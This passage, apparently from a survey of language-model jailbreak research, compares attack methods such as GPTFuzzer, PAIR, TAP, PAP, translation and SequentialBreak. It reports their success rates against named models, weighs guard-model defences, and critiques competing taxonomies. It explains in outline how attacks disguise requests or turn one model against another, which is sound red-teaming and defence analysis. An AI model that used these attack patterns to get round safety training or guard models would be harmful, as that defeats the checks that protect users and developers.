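Hong and colleagues tested more recent models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. They accessed six models through an interface and ran five small open models themselves. They tested each attack on the same 100 requests, half chosen because models often answered them without an attack and half because models seldom did.

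The researchers tested the same requests with and without an attack, so they could count two opposite effects. An attack can turn a safe reply into a harmful one, which they count as a gain, or a harmful reply into a safe one, often because the target fails to understand the altered prompt. The table gives the share of replies that changed in each direction for three groups of attacks.

| Group | Interface models: gained | Interface models: lost | Small open models: gained | Small open models: lost |
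| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search and rewriting with a helper model, including GPTFuzzer, PAIR and TAP | 18.5% | 3.9% | 21.0% | 16.1% |
| Encoding, code and translation | 25.6% | 4.7% | 24.2% | 24.1% |
| Splitting or hiding the request, including persuasion | 20.3% | 4.2% | 20.7% | 21.4% |

On the small open models, encoding or translating a request prevented about as many harmful replies as it produced. The success rate therefore barely differed from that of the plain request, even though nearly half of the outcomes changed. A developer who saw only the success rate might conclude that the attacks had no effect, and would be unprepared for a later model that understood the prompts better.

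The three groups don't match Xu and Parhi's categories, and removing a single method can change how they rank. When the targets had defences, the encoding group led the search group by 2.3 points on the interface models. Without CodeChameleon, which disguises a request as encrypted code, the encoding group trailed by 1.7 points. On the open models, the search group led the splitting group by 3.9 points, but trailed it by 2.0 points without GPTFuzzer.

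Averages over attacks can also hide a weakness. GPT-5.2 gave no harmful replies to the plain requests, and the 16 black-box attacks averaged only 4.7% against it, but GPTFuzzer alone reached 41.8%. This 2023 method could still work on a model released two years later if no guard detected its templates.

Hong and colleagues ran each search against the defended system, whereas Chao and colleagues replayed finished prompts. A filter that looks for banned phrases in replies reduced the average attack success rate on the interface models from 26.5% to 2.7%, but it also cut accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions by 60.6 points, which makes it unusable in practice. PrimeGuard, which assesses a prompt's intent and risk before deciding how the model should handle it, did much better on the open models. It lowered the average attack success rate from 37.9% to 6.9% and GPTFuzzer's rate by 80.8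 points. Multiple-choice accuracy fell by 4 points, but scores on two tests of following detailed instructions fell by 10 to 12 points.

### CASCADE: attacks against repeated plain requests

Luo and Han compared each attack with the plain request sent as many times as the attack's query budget allowed. This removes the advantage that an attack gets merely from having more attempts. They used 100 requests from JailbreakBench and the HarmBench classifier as the judge. These are the success rates for the attacks from Xu and Parhi's scheme:

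| Prompts sent | Budget | Vicuna-7B | Llama 2-7B | Llama 3.1-8B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request | 36 | 94% | 9% | 26% | 63% | 8% | 6% |
| MultiJail | 36 | 100% | 71% | 88% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain request | 80 | 98% | 9% | 27% | 67% | 11% | 9% |
| TAP | 80 | 75% | 34% | 33% | 78% | 36% | 17% |
| GPTFuzzer | 80 | 73% | 39% | 79% | 69% | 34% | 1% |
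| PAP | 80 | 70% | 42% | 94% | 59% | 41% | 3% |

Against Vicuna, repeating the plain request worked better than TAP, GPTFuzzer or PAP. An earlier paper might have presented a 75% success rate against Vicuna as evidence of a strong attack. Against Claude Sonnet 4, only TAP beat the plain request, by 8 points. Against GPT-4o, all three methods succeeded at least three times as often as the plain request.

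MultiJail had no success on GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 in nine languages with four attempts each. This supports Marx and Dunaiski's view that plain translation has become mostly ineffective against strong closed models. The high success rates on small models are less convincing because the HarmBench classifier may have accepted replies that a stricter judge would reject. Nguyen and colleagues' judges disagreed widely about attacks in low-resource languages.

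Luo and Han also used GPT-OSS-20B instead of GPT-4 as the judge in TAP, and instead of ChatGPT to alter templates in GPTFuzzer, so their results apply to cheaper versions of the attacks. MultiJail's rates are not directly comparable with those of the other methods because it had a smaller budget.

The strongest attack in the study was SequentialBreak, which is not on Xu and Parhi's list. It places the request among other prompts in a longer task, and it succeeded on 98% of requests against GPT-4o and 60% against Claude Sonnet 4. This adds to the evidence that hiding a request can work on models that resist direct versions of it.

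Luo and Han tested the defences against five attacks they had selected as representative. Two of these, SequentialBreak and ReNeLLM, disguise the request, but none of the five is from Xu and Parhi's list. WildGuard, a guard model that can screen either prompts or replies, reduced success by an average of 79.9% when it checked prompts and 70.8% when it checked replies, relative to each attack's undefended rate. Combining two prompt guards and two reply guards reduced success by 94.6% and added about half a second per message.

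The combination also reduced attack success on two newer small models, by 92.3% on GPT-5.4 mini and 96.1% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It wrongly rejected 8.0% and 7.2%, respectively, of 250 harmless prompts chosen to resemble harmful ones. A lighter pair of guards that checked only prompts wrongly rejected 1.2% on each model, but reduced attack success less, by 90.4% and 84.8%. A company serving many users with legitimate but sensitive questions might reasonably choose the lighter pair.

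This evidence includes little data on the newest flagship models. Luo and Han ran pilot tests on the most advanced closed models, but success rates were close to zero, which left too few successes to compare defences. However, they tested only single-turn attacks, and RedDarwin's high success rates on 2026 models show that other methods can do much better.

### The same attack in different tests

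All three studies ran GPTFuzzer on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, with very different results:

| Test | Plain request | GPTFuzzer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chu and colleagues | 39% | 25% |
| Luo and Han, 80 attempts | 27% | 79% |
| Hong and colleagues | 41% | 90% |

The attack made the model safer in the first test but was highly effective in the other two. The studies used different requests, judges, helper models and query budgets, so we cannot tell which difference mattered most. A larger budget alone seems unlikely to explain the results, because Hong and colleagues' search methods averaged only 2.4 logged calls per request on the open models. Comparisons within one study are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between studies, but they apply only to the versions of the attacks that the study ran.

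The target's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, can matter just as much. Park and colleagues found attack prompts for seven open models in their default state, then replayed them after adding system prompts. These described five personality traits and had nothing to do with safety. On Llama 2-7B, a system prompt describing a conscientious character raised LAA's success rate from 2% to 58%. It raised PAIR's by only 4 percentage points, so it changed the ranking of the attacks as well as their success rates.

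Personality prompts can also make attacks less successful. AutoDAN, a white-box attack, succeeded on 54% of requests against Llama 3.1-8B by default but on only 2% with one of the personality prompts. Another test used 15 role descriptions of the kind that users share online. With these, the success rate ranged from 10 percentage points below the default of 14% to 50 points above it. A company that gives a model a role in its product would need to repeat the tests with that role in place.

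## Methods that fit more than one category, and other classifications

Xu and Parhi place each of their eleven methods in a single category. However, they define the direct class by how an attacker produces a prompt and the indirect class by what the prompt conceals, so an attack can meet both definitions or neither. On a strict reading, only four of the eleven methods meet their own class's definition and not the other's.

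### Five borderline cases

A basic translation attack sends the soup question once, in Zulu. A machine-learning model, the translation service, produces the prompt, but nothing refines it, so the attack meets only half of the definition of a direct attack. MultiJail fits the definition even less, because it is a dataset of translations written by native speakers. Translation hides the request from a keyword filter built for English, which finds no match in the prompt, but a Zulu speaker would read a plain question about soup. If the request counts as plain, translation fits neither the direct nor the indirect class.

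PAIR fits both the direct and indirect categories. Its attacker model writes and refines the prompts, as a direct attack requires. Chao and colleagues also instruct that model to use role-play, logical argument and appeals to authority, and role-play produced most of PAIR's successes on Vicuna. Xu and Parhi class other methods that use these techniques as indirect. Persona Modulation relies on role-play, and PAP's stronger techniques include logical appeals and endorsements by authorities. PAIR and PAP could in principle produce identical prompts, and the class of each would depend only on which program wrote it. A guard model that screens single prompts could not distinguish them. The same applies to TAP, which extends PAIR.

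RACE fits more than one category. It counts as indirect because it disguises the request as a reasoning problem, but its rejection-feedback module also rewrites failed questions, which is iterative refinement by a model. In Xu and Parhi's account, RACE also plans the attack as a finite state machine, with a fixed set of conversation stages and rules for how queries move the conversation between them. An attacker model that refines prompts within such a plan comes close to the definition of a rule-based attack.

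GPTFuzzer fits the direct class best, since it keeps the question in plain words and changes only the template around it. This label is open to doubt because Xu and Parhi say that implicit attacks "disguise malicious intent within the context", and a fictional scenario is a kind of context, even with the question in full view. The judge's verdict shapes the next prompt, so GPTFuzzer has a refinement loop, but it is a simple one because the verdict affects only the choice of templates and not how ChatGPT alters them.

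Whether J2 is a direct attack depends on what "direct" means. Xu and Parhi list it as one, while Kritz and colleagues contrast it with "direct jailbreaking", by which they mean prompting a target for harmful content, whether an expert, an algorithm or a language model writes the prompt. They consider J2 different because it first turns a refusal-trained model into an attacker. By this definition, PAIR is direct even when its prompts are heavily disguised, because it doesn't require jailbreaking the attacker model first.

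That contrast applies only to J2's first step. Once the attacker model has agreed, it prompts the target much as PAIR's attacker does. The first step also has a precedent in Persona Modulation, where a person wrote a prompt that got GPT-4 to help attack several models, including GPT-4 itself. Kritz and colleagues, however, say they are the first to introduce the idea of jailbreaking a model to jailbreak others.

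J2 is also a borderline case within the direct class. Preset strategies characterize rule-based attacks, and eight of the nine strategies in J2's main test were preset. J2's attacker could learn from its failures under every strategy, but PAIR's attacker also reads its own failed attempts.

### Refinement and disguise as separate questions

These cases are easier to sort with two separate questions: does the attack have a refinement loop, and does the prompt disguise the request?

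| | Request in plain words | Request disguised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Refinement loop** | GPTFuzzer | PAIR, TAP, J2, RACE, DIE |
| **No refinement loop** | Low-resource-language attacks, MultiJail | Puzzler, Persona Modulation, PAP |

The six direct methods fall into three of the four cells, and the five indirect methods fall into two. Only GPTFuzzer, Puzzler, Persona Modulation and PAP fit exactly one definition. The five methods in the top right cell fit both, and the two in the bottom left fit neither.

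Some of these placements are debatable. PAP is in the bottom row because the judge's verdict determines only whether the attack continues, not what the next prompt contains. J2's attacker can ask openly but would rarely succeed that way. DIE's placement is the least certain because Xu and Parhi describe prompts adapted to earlier replies but don't describe a search guided by a judge.

The grid helps to explain why one defence affected some direct attacks much more than others. When Chu and colleagues added the guard model Prompt-Guard, GPTFuzzer almost stopped working, while PAIR and TAP lost little effectiveness. All three are direct and rule-based, but GPTFuzzer, in the left column, leaves the question plain, while PAIR and TAP, in the right column, disguise it. DrAttack, which also disguises the request, lost about as little as PAIR. Plain requests in Zulu are an exception, since Prompt-Guard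 hardly affected them. GPTFuzzer's failure may also be due more to its familiar templates than to its plain question.

The rows concern what an attacker gains from a refusal. SelfDefend's refusals name the harmful part of a prompt, which helps ordinary users who have phrased something badly. PAIR's or RACE's attacker model could also use this information to decide what to change. Puzzler would gain nothing, because it never uses the target's reply. A developer worried about attacks in the top row might therefore prefer a refusal without an explanation, although this would be less helpful to honest users.

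Modifying a method can also move it to a different cell, so a published attack's cell describes only that version. Marx and Dunaiski's scripted conversations gained a human refinement loop when native speakers adapted the messages to the replies. The programs in RedDarwin's library can specify what to do after a partial refusal, which adds a loop to an attack that had none.

The grid loses a good deal of detail:

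- **The kind of disguise.** Clues, personas, persuasion and reasoning problems share a column, although a guard might catch one and miss another.
- **The number of prompts.** PAP has no loop but can send 400 prompts per request, while Puzzler sends one.
- **Learning.** PAIR and J2 share a cell, so the grid doesn't show that J2 can choose a new strategy after a failure. It also doesn't distinguish an attacker that starts afresh from one with a library.
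- **Language.** Generation Exploitation sends the original question under different randomness settings, which puts it in the same cell as translation into Zulu. The two have almost nothing else in common, and refusal training in Zulu would do nothing against Generation Exploitation.

Both questions are also matters of degree. For example, PAP hides much less of the request than Puzzler does, so one could reasonably draw the line between "plain" and "disguised" in more than one place.

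### Conflicting uses of the same terms

In *A Survey on Large Language Models with Multilingualism*, Huang, Mo and colleagues (2024) use "rule-based" in almost the opposite sense to Xu and Parhi, for prompts that people design from experience or collect from websites and forums. They contrast these with "LLM-based" attacks, in which a separate language model writes or improves the prompts. PAIR and GPTFuzzer, two of Xu and Parhi's three rule-based methods, count as LLM-based under this classification.

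| | Rule-based in Xu and Parhi | Rule-based in Huang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who writes new prompts | A language model | People |
| Do the prompts change during the attack? | Yes | No |
| What the rules are | Strategies that guide the model | The content of the prompt itself |
| Examples | GPTFuzzer, PAIR, TAP | DeepInception (nested stories), collected role-play prompts |

The difference matters for defense. Huang and colleagues write that rule-based prompts work in a narrow area and are easy to defend against because they are static. A developer who applied this to Xu and Parhi's category would block a list of known prompts, but PAIR would generate new ones. Xu and Parhi also confusingly call the strategies "pre-trained". They seem to mean that people set them in advance, since PAIR's strategies come from written instructions and not from training.

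"Indirect" can also refer to how an attack's text reaches the model, as it does in prompt injection. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the word this way for PANDORA, an attack that places malicious content in a document collection that a model consults before it answers. Such an attack would not be indirect by Xu and Parhi's definition if the planted text stated its purpose openly. PANDORA succeeded 64.3% of the time on ChatGPT and 34.8% on GPT-4.

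### Where other classifications put the same methods

Chu and colleagues' JailbreakRadar sorts 17 attacks by whether they modify the original question and how they produce the modified prompt, two criteria also set out on its web page, *Jailbreak Taxonomy*. The first criterion separates only Generation Exploitation from the other 16 attacks, because adding text before or after a question counts as a modification. The second divides those 16 into five categories, based on human templates, obfuscation, heuristics, feedback and fine-tuning.

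Chu and colleagues define heuristic methods as those that use random changes or genetic algorithms, and feedback methods as those that make targeted changes using gradients or scores. GPTFuzzer counts as heuristic, although its search also depends on a judge's verdicts. All three heuristic methods start from existing jailbreak prompts and none of the four feedback methods does, so this property separates the two categories in practice. It is not one of the two official criteria, but it best predicted which attacks the defences would stop.

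Yi and colleagues divide attacks into white-box and black-box, then into subclasses. All eleven of Xu and Parhi's methods are black-box, so only the subclasses can distinguish them. Two of these subclasses contain both methods that Xu and Parhi call direct and methods they call indirect. Prompt rewriting, which covers ciphers, low-resource languages and genetic algorithms, includes translation attacks and GPTFuzzer from the direct class and Puzzler from the indirect class. Generation by language models includes PAIR and TAP from the direct class and PAP and Persona Modulation from the indirect class.

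These subclasses also overlap. GPTFuzzer has ChatGPT rewrite its templates, so it could equally belong to the subclass of methods that use language models. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that attackers increasingly combine techniques, for example by having a language model make the random changes in a genetic algorithm.

Classifying methods as either white-box or black-box also works poorly for those in between, such as AdvPrompter, which needs gray-box access. *Jailbreak Taxonomy* marks AdvPrompter as not requiring white-box access, while the corresponding table in the paper marks it as not black-box. Both entries are correct, but a reader who saw only the first could conclude that AdvPrompter is black-box, and one who saw only the second could conclude that it is white-box.

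Another approach sorts attacks by the weakness they exploit. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* starts from Wei and colleagues' two explanations, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, and adds a third, lack of robustness. A model lacks robustness when its safety training covers some kinds of harmful request too thinly, so that a small change of wording can get past the refusal. A fourth class contains attacks that exploit at least two of these weaknesses.

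In this classification, translation comes under mismatched generalisation, as it does for Yong and colleagues. PAP and Persona Modulation come under competing objectives because they give the model a further goal that conflicts with refusing. TAP comes under lack of robustness, as a sophisticated form of paraphrasing. But a method that appears to be PAIR comes under competing objectives. In this method, an attacker model writes prompts with secondary goals and tries them on the target until one works or it reaches a limit. PAIR is in effect TAP without branching and pruning, so it is hard to see why the two methods' final prompts would exploit different weaknesses.

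The table sets these four classifications side by side. A dash means that the method is not among those classified.

| Method | Xu and Parhi | Chu and colleagues | Yi and colleagues | *A Domain-Based Taxonomy* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation | Direct, translation-based | Obfuscation | Black-box, prompt rewriting | Mismatched generalisation |
| PAIR | Direct, rule-based | Feedback | Black-box, generation by language models | Competing objectives (apparently) |
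| TAP | Direct, rule-based | Feedback | Black-box, generation by language models | Lack of robustness |
| PAP | Indirect, implicit | – | Black-box, generation by language models | Competing objectives |
| Persona Modulation | Indirect, implicit | – | Black-box, generation by language models | Competing objectives |
| LAA | – | Heuristic | White-box, gradient-based | Mixed |
| Generation Exploitation | – | Parameter-based | White-box, based on output probabilities | Mismatched generalisation |

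The classifications can differ widely, as they do for LAA. Its search uses no gradients, but Yi and colleagues discuss it among the gradient-based attacks, presumably because it appends a string as GCG does. The mixed label describes LAA best because its ready-made template and its string seem to work in different ways.

Huang and colleagues discuss Generation Exploitation among multilingual attacks, in a passage on ciphers, although it neither translates nor encodes the question.

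Most of these classifications treat translation as a way of obscuring the request, which makes it resemble Xu and Parhi's indirect class more than their direct one. Grouping it with ciphers has a drawback, however. On AdvBench requests, with a GPT-4 Turbo judge, Huang and colleagues report these success rates for three attacks in their multilingual class:

| Target | Translation | CipherChat | CodeChameleon |
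| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 63% | 75% | 72% |
| Llama 2-13B | 0% | 90% | 67% |
| Vicuna-7B | 94% | 28% | 80% |

The three attacks perform similarly on GPT-4, but translation fails completely on Llama 2-13B and does best on Vicuna-7B. A developer who tested only one of them could draw the wrong conclusion about the others. The 94% on Vicuna-7B is uncertain because it may include many replies that only restated the request.

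### Several labels for one method

Hong and colleagues first sorted the studies with GPT-4.1, then reviewed them by hand and gave each method every category label that applied. They contrast this with another review from 2026, which classifies a method that fits several categories by its dominant mechanism, and argue that a single label would hide combinations.

Low-resource languages, for instance, appear in two places in their scheme, because translation is both a form of obfuscation and a way to exploit a gap in the model's defences. One study appears under both black-box and white-box attacks. RACE would be easy to classify, since it could take labels for hidden intent, prompts written by a language model and multi-turn conversations. The grid above works the same way, with only two labels.

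Hong and colleagues also label the weakness an attack exploits separately from the attack procedure. This avoids the problem with PAIR and TAP, because they can exploit the same weakness but search differently.

Giving an attack more than one label makes results harder to summarise. If RACE counts as both a hidden-intent attack and a multi-turn attack, a comparison between those two groups partly compares RACE with itself. The number of possible combinations also doubles with each yes-or-no label, so ten labels allow 1,024 combinations, most of which would contain no published attack.

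### Choosing a classification

The best argument for Xu and Parhi's scheme is its simplicity. Their survey also covers backdoors, prompt injection and denial-of-service attacks, and they want it to serve as a tutorial. A reader new to the subject can remember two classes and five categories more easily than several overlapping lists of labels.

The direct class also highlights how much the attacker model does. It does nothing in translation attacks, alters templates that people wrote in GPTFuzzer, writes its own prompts within fixed strategies in PAIR and TAP, and can choose the strategy in J2. None of the other classifications in the table has a separate category for attackers that improve their strategies. That category had one example in 2025, but RedDarwin, Red-TTT and GPT-Red have since made it more important.

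However, Xu and Parhi's scheme has no rule for an attack that meets both definitions, and the obvious rules don't reproduce their table. If every disguised attack counted as indirect, PAIR, TAP and J2 would become indirect. If every attack with a refinement loop counted as direct and all others as indirect, RACE and DIE would become direct, and the two translation entries would become indirect.

A more charitable reading is that Xu and Parhi sort methods by their main contribution. PAIR's designers contributed a search procedure that happened to use role-play, while PAP's designers contributed a set of persuasion techniques and tried them in turn. This reading explains every placement except the two translation entries, whose contribution was neither a loop nor a hidden purpose. But it classifies the papers more than the attacks, so it can't be used to place a program that RedDarwin made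 by combining two published methods, or a suspicious prompt that a developer finds in a log with no paper to consult.

For practical decisions, a developer would usually do better with another classification. Classifying attacks by the access they require is a good starting point for deciding whether to release a model's weights or show users its log probabilities, because white-box attacks become possible only if the developer does so. For choosing a guard model, it matters more whether an attack starts from known prompts and how it disguises the request. Rate limits depend on the number of failed prompts, which is not a category in any of these classifications.

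Classifying attacks by the weakness they exploit is the most useful approach for repairing a model, provided the weakness is identified correctly. Mismatched generalisation calls for safety training on more kinds of text, while competing objectives call for training on prompts that set helpfulness against safety. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy* also separates unfamiliar input, such as a rare language, from interference with the output, such as changed randomness settings. A company can largely prevent this interference without retraining the model by not giving users control of those settings.

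However, an attack's class usually depends on what the prompt looks like, not on evidence from inside the model. Researchers could test the classes by training a model to refuse harmful requests in Zulu and seeing which attacks stop working. If plain translation then failed but PAP succeeded as often as before, that would support putting them in different classes. If both failed, the two classes might not reflect separate weaknesses.

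Multiple labels are best for choosing a set of attacks to test. A developer who picked one method from each of Xu and Parhi's categories might choose PAIR, plain translation, J2, RACE and DIE. Four of these five are in the same cell of the grid, and the set would lack a single-prompt disguise such as Puzzler's and an attack built on known templates. Replacing PAIR with GPTFuzzer and RACE with Puzzler would fill all four cells and still cover all five categories.
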